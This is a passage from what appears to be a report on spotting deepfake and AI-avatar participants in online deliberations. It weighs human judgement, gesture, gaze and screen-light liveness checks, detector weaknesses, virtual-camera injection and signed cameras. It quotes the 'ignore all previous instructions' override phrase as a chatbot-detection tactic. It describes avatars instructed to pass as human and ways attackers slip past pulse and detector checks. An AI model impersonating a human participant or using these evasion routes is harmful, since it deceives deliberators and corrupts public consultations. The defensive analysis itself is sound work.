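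A slow connection, such as a poor rural line, can also leave a real participant's lips out of sync with their voice throughout a session, the same fault that made some employers suspect that job applicants were fake. Turning the camera off to save bandwidth avoids this, but then the group has no face to judge and may wonder why the camera is off.

Müller and Choong cite earlier work in which preconceptions about accents and background noise misled listeners. Accents matter more in a deliberation than in a listening game, because organisers invite people from every region and from immigrant communities. Participants in Yan and colleagues' study were wary of anyone who seemed scripted. But people often read from notes when nervous or speaking a second language, and the 45-second turns on the Stanford platform give everyone a reason to prepare.

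Some disabilities produce signs that people associate with machines. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, a stroke can leave one side of the face still, and some blind participants do not look towards the camera. A person who cannot speak may use a device that reads typed words aloud in a synthetic voice. A listener would be right to conclude that the voice is artificial, even though the participant is a real person giving their own views.

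People can also suspect a synthetic participant when there is none. In an experiment reported in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), AI agents took part in some discussions but not others. In the groups without AI, 61% of people believed that someone in their discussion was an AI agent.

Open suspicion would change what people get out of a deliberation, though these experiments do not measure how much. Participants are supposed to weigh each other's reasons, and they have little cause to do so with someone they take for a program. A woman who describes losing her job to an automated hiring system may not speak again if another member asks whether she is real, and if she leaves early, the poll also loses her answers.

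The tactics that work best for detecting a chatbot are bad for a discussion because they are rude to other participants. Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Small talk was the most common approach, and questions about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least effective. An organiser can limit the damage by asking participants to report doubts privately to staff, who can then contact the person concerned without telling the group.

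### Several hours, nine companions and local questions

A deliberation gives people more information about each other than a 13-second clip does. Each participant spends hours with nine others, some of whom may know the place where that participant claims to live. It is reasonable to expect those nine to recognise a synthetic participant more reliably than viewers of a clip, but the available evidence is mixed.

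Jones and Bergen's experiments offer only slight support for the idea that more time helps. Among paid online participants, LLaMa-3.1-405B won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute games, a drop that chance could easily produce. In the longer games, interrogators still did no better than guessing against LLaMa or GPT-5, and those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or several hours might be harder for the machine. Longer video sessions also give the picture more chances to fail, as it did in Murcia.

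Group judgement could help a great deal if members made their mistakes independently. The table applies Chen and Goh's rates to the same 500 participants and changes only how many people must suspect someone before the organiser acts.

| Who must suspect the participant | Synthetic participants flagged, of 10 | Real people flagged, of 490 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 7 | 103 | 7% |
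| Two people, both of them | 5 | 22 | 19% |
| At least five of nine companions | 9 | 12 | 44% |

A vote among nine companions would catch more fakes than a single moderator and wrongly flag about a ninth as many real people if the members' mistakes were independent, but in practice they would not be. If a bad connection makes someone's lips lag behind their voice, all nine companions see it, and most may draw the same wrong conclusion. A very good avatar would also fool them all. Voting adds nothing if each voter is only guessing, as the members of Yan and colleagues' text groups were. The figures in the last row are therefore close to the best that a group with these individual error rates could do.

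Some evidence suggests that people notice things in video that software misses. According to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 1,900 people rated the faces in 70 short videos and did better than the algorithms tested on the same task, although people were at chance on still images.

Training also helps a little. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught people to look for typical faults in generated face images, such as hair that merges with skin. Most of the 524 participants' scores against the various image generators improved, and the 342 who returned five months later had not got significantly worse. In Müller and Choong's game, players who learned the right answer after each recording went from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. That gain is useful for a moderator, but it is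 far from enough to reach a false flag rate of 1.5%.

Some evidence also supports asking about local life. Students at the University of California San Diego, who could ask witnesses about campus lunch spots and current slang, were fooled less often than participants recruited online. LLaMa won 45% of its games against the students and 65% against the online participants. But GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games against the students, although the researchers had given the models only a few facts that students would share, such as the current course schedule.

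An attacker could give an avatar detailed local knowledge, or let it search the web while it waits to speak. Local knowledge may even suggest that a participant is synthetic, since Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human for *not* knowing something. A real participant who moved to town last month would also do badly on questions about the area.

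Local questions may be more useful against a human impostor, who may never have visited the place on the sign-up form. Against an impostor, they test whether the participant is eligible more than whether a live person is present. Someone also has to be able to judge the answers, and in a national poll with randomly assigned rooms, often nobody else in the room comes from the same town.

Close acquaintance would be a stronger safeguard than a shared town, but it may not be enough in text. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an AI system that imitated one member of their team, using ten years of private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with both the real person and the imitation, and 13 correctly picked the real person. With so few players, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The game set a topic, partly to stop players from asking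 about things only the real person would know, such as what a friend had given them for their last birthday. Members of a deliberation couldn't ask such questions either, because they have no shared history.

Organisers could measure much of this themselves by holding a rehearsal with volunteers who have agreed that some participants may be synthetic. They could add a few avatars, ask everyone at the end whom they suspected, and compare the answers with the truth. The avatars would cost very little. The rehearsal would also show how often people in that kind of meeting mistake a real participant for a fake, a rate that all the calculations above took from studies of recorded clips.

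## Automated liveness checks and what they measured

A liveness check tests whether a camera is showing a living person who is there at that moment. Banks run these checks when customers open accounts on a phone, and an organiser could add one to a video deliberation. False pictures can reach the software in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone shows a false face to a real camera, for example on a screen or as a mask. In an injection attack, someone feeds false video into the software in place of the camera's picture. Live face swaps and avatars usually reach the software by injection, through a program that the computer detects as a webcam.

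| Check | Physical fact behind it | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive analysis of the picture | A camera records a real face in one piece, while software leaves traces such as seams or odd skin texture | Nothing |
| Random challenge | A real face looks right from any angle and behind a hand | Turn, smile or cover the face on request |
| Gaze | People look at a speaker's face, and look away more when they talk | Nothing, but the software must know what is on their screen |
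| Screen light | A face and its eyes reflect light from the screen in front of them | Sit through a flash or a pattern |
| Audio and video together | A forger has to get both the voice and the picture right | Nothing |

A challenge is an unpredictable request, such as to turn the head. An early paper, *DF-Captcha* (2022), suggested asking a suspicious caller to press on their nose or turn around, because deepfake developers seldom have the footage to train a model on such actions.

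A challenge works differently against face swaps and autonomous avatars. A program that checks only for the movement will accept a face swap, because the face on screen turns left when the performer does. Against face swaps, the challenge is meant to make the software draw something difficult, which gives a detector more faults to find. An autonomous avatar has no performer, so it may have difficulty carrying out the instruction at all.

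### AUC, APCER and BPCER

Most detectors give each video a score for how suspicious it looks, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a video counts as fake. AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine video. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every fake above every genuine video has an AUC of 1.

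Once a threshold is set, testers measure the liveness check's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The first, called the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The second, called the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

### Random gestures against live face swaps

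Anton Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology tested random challenges against current face-swap software in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, published in October 2026. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions as themselves and twelve under another person's face, for a total of 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. Half of the swaps used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion. The researchers matched each false face to the volunteer's gender and ethnic group, since a mismatch tends to spoil the swap.

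In each session, the participant held still for two seconds and then performed between five and nine random actions, such as leaning the head, smiling, covering an eye, or covering the mouth while turning left. One program prompted the actions and checked that the participant completed them within the time limit, while a passive detector called UCF scored the video frames for signs of forgery. UCF's training data included no output from either face-swap program.

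UCF reached an AUC of 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 over the gestures. If the scores of genuine and fake sessions follow bell curves of the same width, a detector set to turn away 1% of genuine people would catch about 25% of the fakes at an AUC of 0.878 and about 81% at 0.988.

Some of this gain may come from watching for longer. The gestures supplied five or more stretches of video to average, compared with one two-second stretch of holding still, and the experiment had no equally long period without gestures. The AUC for any one kind of gesture was much lower than 0.988:

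| What the volunteer did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head movements gave the highest AUC against FaceFusion and the second highest against DeepFaceLive, just behind doing two things at once. Expressions added little. With only six volunteers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The only one whose 95% interval excludes zero is the drop in AUC when volunteers covered part of their face under FaceFusion, which means that challenge helped the attacker. This is probably because FaceFusion ran with an optional mask that keeps objects such as hands in front of the swapped face, but Firc and colleagues did not test it without the mask.

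Attackers were also slower. The median time to pass the check was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion. The median difference between a volunteer's attacks and their own genuine sessions was one second. Timing alone distinguished attacks from genuine sessions with a per-session AUC of 0.732. The delay includes the time the software needs to draw the face and send it through the virtual camera, so faster hardware would reduce it. A participant who has a slow connection or needs longer to read the instruction would show the same delay.

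### What those error rates would do in a meeting of 500

The complete system, which combined the detector scores with the check on whether people had done the gestures, judged 102 of the 108 sessions correctly. It falsely rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%) and falsely accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%). Because these counts are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 3% to 26% for false rejection and about 0.3% to 10% for false acceptance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 36 genuine sessions came from the same six people and one person's face or lighting could account for several failures.

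If all ten synthetic participants in the earlier example of 500 were face swaps, the system would stop nine or ten of them. It would also turn away about 54 of the 490 genuine participants, though the interval runs from 15 to 128. Roughly one rejection in seven would be correct. That is better than the one in fifteen from moderators who judge as well as viewers of recorded clips, but it is still poor grounds for removing anybody.

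An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed than one who gets a single attempt at the 2.8% error rate. If attempts are independent, 25 of them give even odds of at least one success. The man arrested in Murcia allegedly made 38 attempts at a video identity check, and at this error rate at least one of 38 independent attempts would succeed about two times in three. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a face and lighting that work can use them again. An organiser should therefore limit the number of tries per invitation.

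The researchers also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, and did not record how many there were. A real system would reject these sessions, whether they came from genuine users or attackers, so its false rejection rate would be higher than 11.1% and its false acceptance rate might be lower than 2.8%.

### GOTCHA and the earlier tools

The largest earlier experiment on challenges is now mostly of historical interest. For *GOTCHA* (2022), Mittal, Hegde and Memon recorded 47 people performing eight challenges, including putting on sunglasses, sticking out the tongue and pressing a finger into the cheek. They then used three programs to put each person's face on the other 46, producing more than 55,000 fake clips.

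Two established passive detectors did about as well as guessing on these clips, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.54. A detector the team built for the purpose reached 0.801. Human judges did better than the software, reaching 0.886 on a sample of the clips when they had a challenge to watch. The challenges also made real people look somewhat more fake, raising the judges' scores for genuine videos by 12%. Flashing lights confused the judges most.

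Covering the face with a hand was the most effective challenge in GOTCHA, but in the Brno experiment it worked worse against FaceFusion than holding still. The programs used in GOTCHA mostly could not draw an object in front of a face, and FaceFusion can. An organiser who followed the older study's recommendation would have picked the one gesture that now seems to help an attacker.

Mittal and colleagues foresaw this and spent about three weeks training an improved version of one program, which handled several of the challenges with few visible faults. They responded by setting several challenges in a row. By the fourth, both the human and the automated scores for the improved fake were close to 90%, well above the 37% at which they treated a video as fake. The sequence takes less than a minute.

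They also asked 25 people how willing they would be to do each task to verify themselves in an online meeting. Turning the head was the most acceptable challenge, and shining a flash at the face was the least. Head turns also did well in the Brno experiment, so they are a sensible default for a consultation.

### Where the eyes look

A gaze check uses information about what the person on camera can see, which the organiser of a video call has but a detector of recorded clips lacks. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) filmed 47 volunteers in conversations of about 11 minutes with a member of the research team. For each webcam frame, software estimated where on the screen the volunteer was looking, measured how far that point was from the other person's eyes, nose and mouth, and recorded who was speaking.

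People look at a partner's face more when listening than when talking, and face swaps reproduce this pattern imperfectly. When researchers swapped other faces onto recordings using two programs, the gaze in the DeepFaceLive versions was more scattered than in the originals, while the gaze in the FaceShifter versions was less varied.

A small neural network judged whether callers were real or fake from one minute of conversation, and was right 82% of the time on average. It was right 99% of the time against FaceShifter alone, but only 73% against DeepFaceLive, the more convincing program. Combining ten overlapping one-minute segments raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. If the network misjudged real and fake callers equally often, at 82% accuracy it would wrongly flag about 88 of 490 genuine participants, so it could support another check but not replace it.

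Kohler and colleagues tested only conversations between two people. With ten faces on screen, most of them thumbnails, the software would have trouble identifying which one a participant was watching, because its gaze estimates are off by about 4.2 centimetres on average. The Stanford platform enlarges the current speaker's picture, which would help, but its queue gives people a reason to look down at their notes and away from everyone.

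### Light from the screen

A participant's screen lights their face, and the organiser controls part of what the screen shows. In *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, Gerstner and Farid (2022) proposed varying the light from the display and measuring whether the face changes in response as a real face would.

Room lighting and make-up can hide such changes, so Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, looked at the eyes instead. They briefly showed a simple shape, such as a diamond, on the shared screen. The cornea, the clear front of the eye, works like a small curved mirror, so a real participant's eyes should reflect the shape. The two face-swap and animation programs they tried did not reproduce the reflection. Their recordings of real video calls covered only two people.

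The method depends heavily on how close people sit. The reflection's width in pixels is *Mhrf* / (*wd*(*d* − *f*)), where *h* is the height of the pattern, *r* the radius of the eyeball, *d* the distance to the screen, *f* the camera's focal length, *w* the height of its sensor and *M* the number of pixels in that height. With a pattern 14.5 centimetres tall, an ordinary laptop webcam and a face 30 centimetres away, the reflection is about 16 pixels wide. The Brno volunteers sat 50 to 70 centimetres from the camera, a more usual distance. At 60 centimetres the formula gives about four pixels, too few to tell a diamond from a square.

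A predictable pattern is also easy to forge, because the attacker can add it to the fake eyes. Guo, Wang and Lyu suggest random patterns, or text showing the date and time, but a line of text would be unreadable in a reflection 16 pixels wide.

Two other proposals rely on reaction time or on the behaviour of a phone's camera. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) combines targets that the eyes must follow with random changes in brightness, and lowers the score sharply as the response lags beyond a human eye's reaction time. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) works only on phones. It makes the caller's phone vibrate, which blurs a real face in a predictable way that a face swap may fail to match.

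### Audio and video together

Video calls compress the picture, which destroys many of the small faults that passive detectors look for. In August 2026 the German research organisation Fraunhofer described a prototype that analyses both picture and sound. Its developers trained the audio part partly on public collections of about 19,000 real and 160,000 fake recordings, and added the compression, blur filters and uneven quality of ordinary video calls to the training material. The program runs on a laptop with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a participant's face and voice need not go to an outside server.

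During a call the software shows a probability that a deepfake is present. Martin Steinebach, who leads the work, said that the person in the meeting still has to verify the other party by asking specific questions or calling back on a different channel. The prototype is still a proof of concept, and Fraunhofer has published no error rates for it. Fraunhofer plans to warn participants directly, which suits a finance department better than a discussion group, where open suspicion does damage and only staff should see the probability.

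### Avatars with nobody behind them

The Brno experiment tested only face swaps, and no published study seems to have asked autonomous avatars to perform random gestures. The closest is *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), which covers 200 live one-to-one conversations between paid volunteers and commercial avatars. The avatars had instructions to pass as human, and the volunteers did not know in advance they would be talking to an AI.

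The researchers ran existing detectors on the recordings and reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The best video detector had an equal error rate of 33% on avatars from one supplier, HeyGen, and did worse than guessing on those from the other, Tavus. The best audio detector had a rate of 23%. A detector that used only the transcript did best, with 8% on HeyGen's avatars and 23% on Tavus's. At 8%, it would flag about 39 of 490 genuine participants, and it might also flag a real person who reads out a chatbot's speech.

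The volunteers did much better than the software. When asked afterwards how long they took to realise they were talking to an AI, 80.5% said less than ten seconds, and only 1% said they never did. They would have learned this from the question itself, so some may have overstated how fast they noticed. The avatars also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, far longer than the newest systems, and a speaking queue would have hidden much of that delay. Even so, this is the best evidence that people can recognise a photographic avatar in a live one-to-one call.

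How an avatar would respond to a gesture challenge depends on its design. AVTR-1 animates one photograph from sound, so it would not turn its head on request unless the attacker added a program to control the head angle. It cannot draw a hand in front of the face. One program in GOTCHA also animated a single image, but from a performer's movements. It reproduced the requested head movement in 73% of clips but the hand over the face in only 11%.

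Newer systems may not have this weakness. Developers now train some avatars to follow instructions about movement, since customers want presenters who can wave or point. *Vidu S1* (2026) describes a real-time avatar model and 500 tests that each include an action instruction. A model that waves when its owner tells it to can also wave when a moderator asks, if the language model behind it passes on the request. For now, hand-over-face challenges probably stop simple avatars but help some face swaps, so an organiser should mix them with head turns.

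### Commercial systems

Commercial products vary more than laboratory results suggest. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested liveness software in two rounds. In the first, two active systems, which ask the user to do something, and two passive ones stopped every attack, but one system missed 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts. Error rates also varied significantly between smartphones, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

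The 2025 round covered six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reported that the best of them, from Identy.io, let through none of the attacks. Results varied widely across the market, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. A perfect score for presentation attacks is little evidence of how well a product detects face swaps that arrive through a virtual camera. An organiser choosing a product for its APCER should ask which attacks the testers used.

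### Whom the checks turn away

The best evidence on genuine users comes from a test by the US General Services Administration. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,991 people who photographed their identity card and face on their own phones for five commercial systems. The systems falsely rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. At those rates, the systems would reject between 51 and 260 of 490 genuine participants.

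These figures cover the whole process, including the document check and the comparison of face and card, with no separate results for the liveness step. The researchers also excluded people who gave up partway, some for technical reasons.

One system rejected Black participants, and people with the darkest skin tones, significantly more often than its average of 15.8%. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often than its average. The system with the lowest error rate showed no significant difference between groups by race, skin tone, age or gender, so unequal treatment is avoidable. The oldest age bracket began at 51, so the results provide little evidence about people over 75, who already rarely take part in consultations.

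In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) studied the liveness step on its own. They trained detectors on images of African and East Asian people, then tested them on images of both groups and of Central Asians. An older type of neural network rejected 10.44% of the genuine images of Central Asians. A newer type rejected 2.89%, about four times its rate for African subjects (0.73%) and six times its rate for East Asian subjects (0.47%).

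Their method brightened and sharpened the images by different amounts depending on the subject's ethnic group. An organiser who copied it would need software that classified each participant by ethnicity before deciding whether they were real, and few public bodies would want to defend that.

For *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four passive detectors twice each on the same number of videos, once with equal numbers of each race, gender and age group and once with a skewed mixture. Balanced data made false alarms more even across groups for all four detectors and made them better overall. At a setting that flags one real video in a thousand, the strongest detector caught 98% of the fakes after balanced training and 80% after skewed training.

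When Wu and colleagues tested the detectors on fakes of the same people who appeared in the real videos, the AUCs fell from above 0.99 to between 0.42 and 0.55. The detectors had apparently learned to tell the two sets of faces apart rather than to tell real video from generated video. An organiser can't rely on a high AUC without knowing that the test ruled out such shortcuts.

Nobody seems to have published error rates by disability for these checks, but some problems are likely. Someone with a stiff neck may not turn far enough for the software to register it, and someone with a tremor may not be able to hold a position. A blind participant cannot read an instruction on screen or follow a moving target. Kohler and colleagues excluded legally blind people from their gaze study, and they warn that their detector could mistake people with a squint, or with social differences that affect gaze,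 for deepfakes. Glare on glasses also caused large errors in the detector's estimates. Darker skin reflects 30 to 50% less light under standard illumination, according to work that Ntung and colleagues cite, so checks that measure how screen light changes the face get a weaker signal from participants with darker skin.

### Fitting a check into a deliberation

An organiser could check participants once at login or several times during the meeting. If the only check is at login, somebody can hand over the laptop or switch on an avatar in the hours that follow. Repeated checks can catch this, but they also wrongly reject more people. If each check rejects 11.1% of genuine participants and the errors are independent, four checks would reject 38% of them at least once.

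Most of this harm disappears if the organiser acts only after someone fails twice in a row. If errors were independent, about six of the 490 genuine participants would fail twice at the Brno rates, and an attacker's chance of getting through would rise from 2.8% to 5.5%, which is a reasonable trade-off. But the errors are surely not independent, because a poor camera or a tremor will cause the same failure the second time. The number of genuine participants who fail twice would therefore be between six and 54, and using a different kind of check for the second attempt would bring it closer to six.

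Software can check everyone at the same moment so that an operator with several seats can't take the checks in turn. This works only if the requests differ between participants. If the software asked all of them to look left, one performer could drive three face swaps in three rooms by turning their head once.

Software can check 500 people at once, while a moderator who spends a minute on each would need more than eight hours. But human judges did better than the software in GOTCHA, and they can allow for a bad connection or a disability. It makes sense for software to check everybody and for staff to see only those who fail twice, in a private video room. At ten minutes each, the staff checks would take one hour for six people and nine hours for 54.

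Staff can use that conversation as the appeal. They can ask the participant to choose another gesture, talk to them freely for a few minutes, or ring the number that received the invitation. Meanwhile, the participant should stay in the discussion. The organiser can flag the account, settle doubtful cases before publishing, and report the results with and without them. Any fake could still influence the others, but removing 54 real people on the day would damage the meeting more than one or two face swaps could.

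People who know they cannot do a gesture check need an alternative before the event. Attackers will ask for one too, and a tick-box exemption would be their easiest way in, so staff should arrange each alternative by phone.

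## How attackers adapt and whether the camera can be trusted

The error rate from a liveness experiment applies only to the attack programs available at the time. Covering the face with a hand exposed most face swaps in 2022, but by 2026 it made one face swap harder to catch. An organiser buying a check for next year's consultation needs to know how quickly such checks become less effective, and whether a trustworthy camera could replace them.

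### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Most deepfake detectors are neural networks trained on one collection of real videos and one of fakes. The network learns whatever separates the two collections, which is often a trace left by the particular programs that made the fakes. Older face swaps, for instance, paste a generated face into a real frame and leave a seam around it. Newer generators draw the whole frame, so a detector that relies on seams has no seam to detect. Researchers call this loss of accuracy on unfamiliar fakes the generalisation gap.

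*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on material that users of social media and of a free detection service had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Three open-source video detectors had AUCs of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 on their original test data, but 0.63, 0.50 and 0.51 on the new collection, an average fall of about 41% (the paper's summary gives 50%). Retraining on part of the collection raised the best of them to 0.82. The best commercial product classified 78% of the videos correctly. People tended to submit videos they could not judge themselves, so the collection was probably harder to classify than typical deepfakes.

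In September 2026, detectors still did worse on newer fakes than on older ones. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) gathered 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video generators. Nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations, scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on these clips, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on a benchmark made up mostly of older kinds of fake.

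Much of this failure comes from old training data. Retraining the best detector on clips from one newer generator raised its AUC to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, but did not improve it on a fourth. Retraining the detector on a different generator's clips lowered its average AUC.

The open-source fakes in DF26 were generated too slowly for use in a live call. Each five-second clip took between 3 and 33 minutes on a data-centre processor, so even the fastest program ran 36 times slower than real time. Live software may be able to produce similar fakes in a few years.

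Two months later, defenders caught up. In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) trained a detector mostly on fakes they had made from real frames. Many new generators work on a compressed version of a video, then use a network called a decoder to turn it back into pixels. The decoder leaves faint traces in everything it draws. The team compressed and decoded real frames with part of one video generator, CogVideoX, then restored the original pixels in a random part of each frame. The detector had to learn the decoder's traces, because nothing else distinguished the copy from the original. The team also trained it on real frames with an altered patch blended in, which taught it to recognise pasted faces.

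TwinD averaged an AUC of 0.963 over 19 collections released between 2019 and 2026. On DF26 it scored 0.958, compared with 0.876 for the best earlier detector on that collection, which averaged only 0.618 over all 19. On DeepSpeak v2, which includes fakes made with FaceFusion and LivePortrait, TwinD scored 0.921. None of the 19 collections contained fakes from CogVideoX, whose decoder TwinD uses. Replacing that decoder with four others lowered the average over 17 generators by 3.3 to 6.2 points, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of decoder.

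In the example of ten fakes among 500 participants, TwinD is a modest improvement. If staff followed up the ten participants with the most suspicious scores, they would find about five of the fakes with TwinD and about three with the earlier detector that did best on DF26. These estimates assume that the fakes are as hard to detect as those in DF26 and that the scores follow bell curves of the same width. Once software has cropped the faces, TwinD needs about 16 seconds on one processor to score 32 frames from each participant.

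Video calls would reduce that advantage. Noise and downscaling hurt TwinD more than earlier detectors, and at the strongest noise level its lead over the best of them disappeared. A webcam in a dim room produces noise, and an attacker can add grain on purpose. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. Platforms also shrink most participants' video to thumbnails, so an organiser would have to analyse each full-size picture first.

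The five newest generators in DF26 had been public for eight to eleven months when TwinD appeared. Commercial detectors may have adapted sooner, but an organiser who uses public tools should expect a similar delay.

### The pulse that fakes were supposed to lack

Some researchers looked for a cue that no generator would reproduce. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so every heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. People can't see the change, but software can measure it from ordinary video. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) argued that fakes did not preserve biological signals like this one. Its detector measured the signal on both cheeks and the middle of the face, and was right about 91% to 96% of the time on four collections of videos.

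Fraunhofer HHI's *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (May 2025) reported that good deepfakes can show a pulse after all. Researchers at the German institute filmed twelve people, used electrocardiograms as a reference, and swapped other faces onto the videos. With DeepFaceLive, one of the live programs in the Brno experiment, the pulse they read from the fake face differed from the performer's own by an average of 3.2 beats per minute, compared with 1.8 for genuine videos.

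A face swap unintentionally reproduces the performer's pulse because it redraws the performer frame by frame, copying the small changes in skin colour along with the expression. Replayed video also preserves these colour changes. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* had already noted that pulse checks catch photographs and most masks but miss good video replays.

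The institute's researchers then proposed looking at how blood flow varies across the face, which a swap may reproduce less well. The security writer Bruce Schneier predicted in *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (2025) that AI models would start mimicking that cue too.

An avatar animated from one photograph has no performer whose pulse it could inherit, so a pulse check ought to work best there. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, tested this with simple classifiers that follow tiny colour changes in a video. They separated real videos from animated photographs with an AUC of 0.998, while a program built to measure a pulse reached only 0.869. The classifiers were detecting flicker between consecutive frames rather than a pulse. They did just as well on the background as on the face, and they still classed nearly all the fakes as fake after Harraq added an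 artificial pulse to the fakes' signals. When Harraq filtered the fast flicker out of the signals, 97% of the fakes passed as real. An attacker would have to smooth the video itself, which is harder than editing a measured signal, but would know from this experiment what to remove.

Harraq's results on real videos matter more to an organiser. Classifiers trained on one collection labelled 99% of the real videos from another collection as fake, and a general-purpose image detector mislabelled 86% to 88% of them. These programs had largely learned to recognise where a video came from, and in a consultation every participant is a new source, with a different camera, room and connection. The tests included only about 100 real videos of nine people, and Harraq used classifiers of the same general design as the published pulse detectors, not FakeCatcher itself.

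*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) raises the same doubt about the tests used to rank detectors, where scores keep rising without a matching improvement on deepfakes in circulation. An organiser can reduce the problem by recording a short clip of everyone at the technical check and comparing participants with each other, rather than applying a fixed laboratory threshold that could wrongly flag many of them.

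### Video that never passed through a camera

A detector analyzes the picture, not how it reached the computer. When a browser joins a call, it accepts whichever camera the operating system offers, including a virtual camera, which is a program that registers as a webcam. Many people use one to add a background or a filter, but an attacker can use one to feed in synthetic video. An attacker can also modify the meeting app or run it in an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone on a computer.

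The best-known standard for liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers how laboratories should test presentation attacks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* points out that injection through a virtual camera is outside the standard's scope.

Researchers have known about the weakness since at least 2022, when Changjiang Li and colleagues showed that deepfakes could get past commercial liveness services, including ones that required users to move. In 2024 Wang and colleagues found similar failures in liveness software for mobile apps, even where the supplier advertised an active test. Both studies are too old to show how any current product performs.

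*Deepfakes in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security company Cantina, mentions a 741% annual rise in injection attacks. The figure is weak evidence because the post does not name the study behind it and describes the Arup call as live deepfakes, although the Hong Kong police said the criminals had played recordings.

In 2024 the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing defences against injection. Laboratories test a system by combining different ways of getting false data into it, such as a virtual camera or an emulated phone, with different kinds of false data, such as a face swap or a replayed video. ISO and IEC have started work on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456.

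In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology expanded its digital identity guidelines to cover injection attacks. Services that verify people remotely must use technical controls, such as checking for virtual cameras and emulators, to raise confidence that a real sensor produced the picture. They must also examine the picture for signs of forgery.

These documents address identity checks rather than group discussions in a browser, but an organiser can still usefully ask a supplier whether an independent laboratory has tested the product against injection. An organiser without a supplier can look at the name of each participant's camera, but an attacker can rename a virtual one. Banning virtual cameras altogether would also affect people who blur their background because they live in one room.

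### Cameras that sign their pictures

One proposed remedy is for the camera to sign its own output. The maker puts a secret key in a protected chip in the camera. When the camera takes a picture, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with the key. Anyone can then check the signature against a certificate from the maker, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) lists this kind of cryptographic provenance among the defences organisations should adopt. Some cameras and phones already sign photographs under an industry standard called C2PA.

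In a live call, the device also has to sign short stretches of video as it records them and include a random number from the organiser, so that an attacker can't replay old signed footage. Calling software compresses and crops the video before it reaches the other participants, which breaks a signature on the original. A more practical option today is a phone app that reads the camera directly. Apple's and Google's systems can certify that the app is unmodified and runs on a genuine phone, and the app can then check the picture before anything else can alter it.

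Either version excludes people. Suppose 20% of the 500 participants have only an old phone or a laptop with an ordinary webcam. The organiser must turn away 100 people, lend them devices, or let them in without the check. Lending phones at $200 each costs $20,000, though the organiser can reuse them. If the organiser waives the check, attackers will claim to have old laptops to avoid it.

The method also gives a few manufacturers control over whose video counts as genuine. Someone who has installed an alternative operating system may fail the check, even though the operating system is irrelevant to the consultation. Manufacturers also make mistakes. In 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

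A more basic limit is that a signature certifies only the recording, not the scene in front of the camera. An attacker can point a genuine phone at a good screen showing an avatar, and the phone will sign the recording correctly. Signed capture still helps because it forces the attacker back to presentation attacks like this one, which laboratories have tested for years. The attacker also needs a phone and a screen for each fake participant.

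### RoboFake

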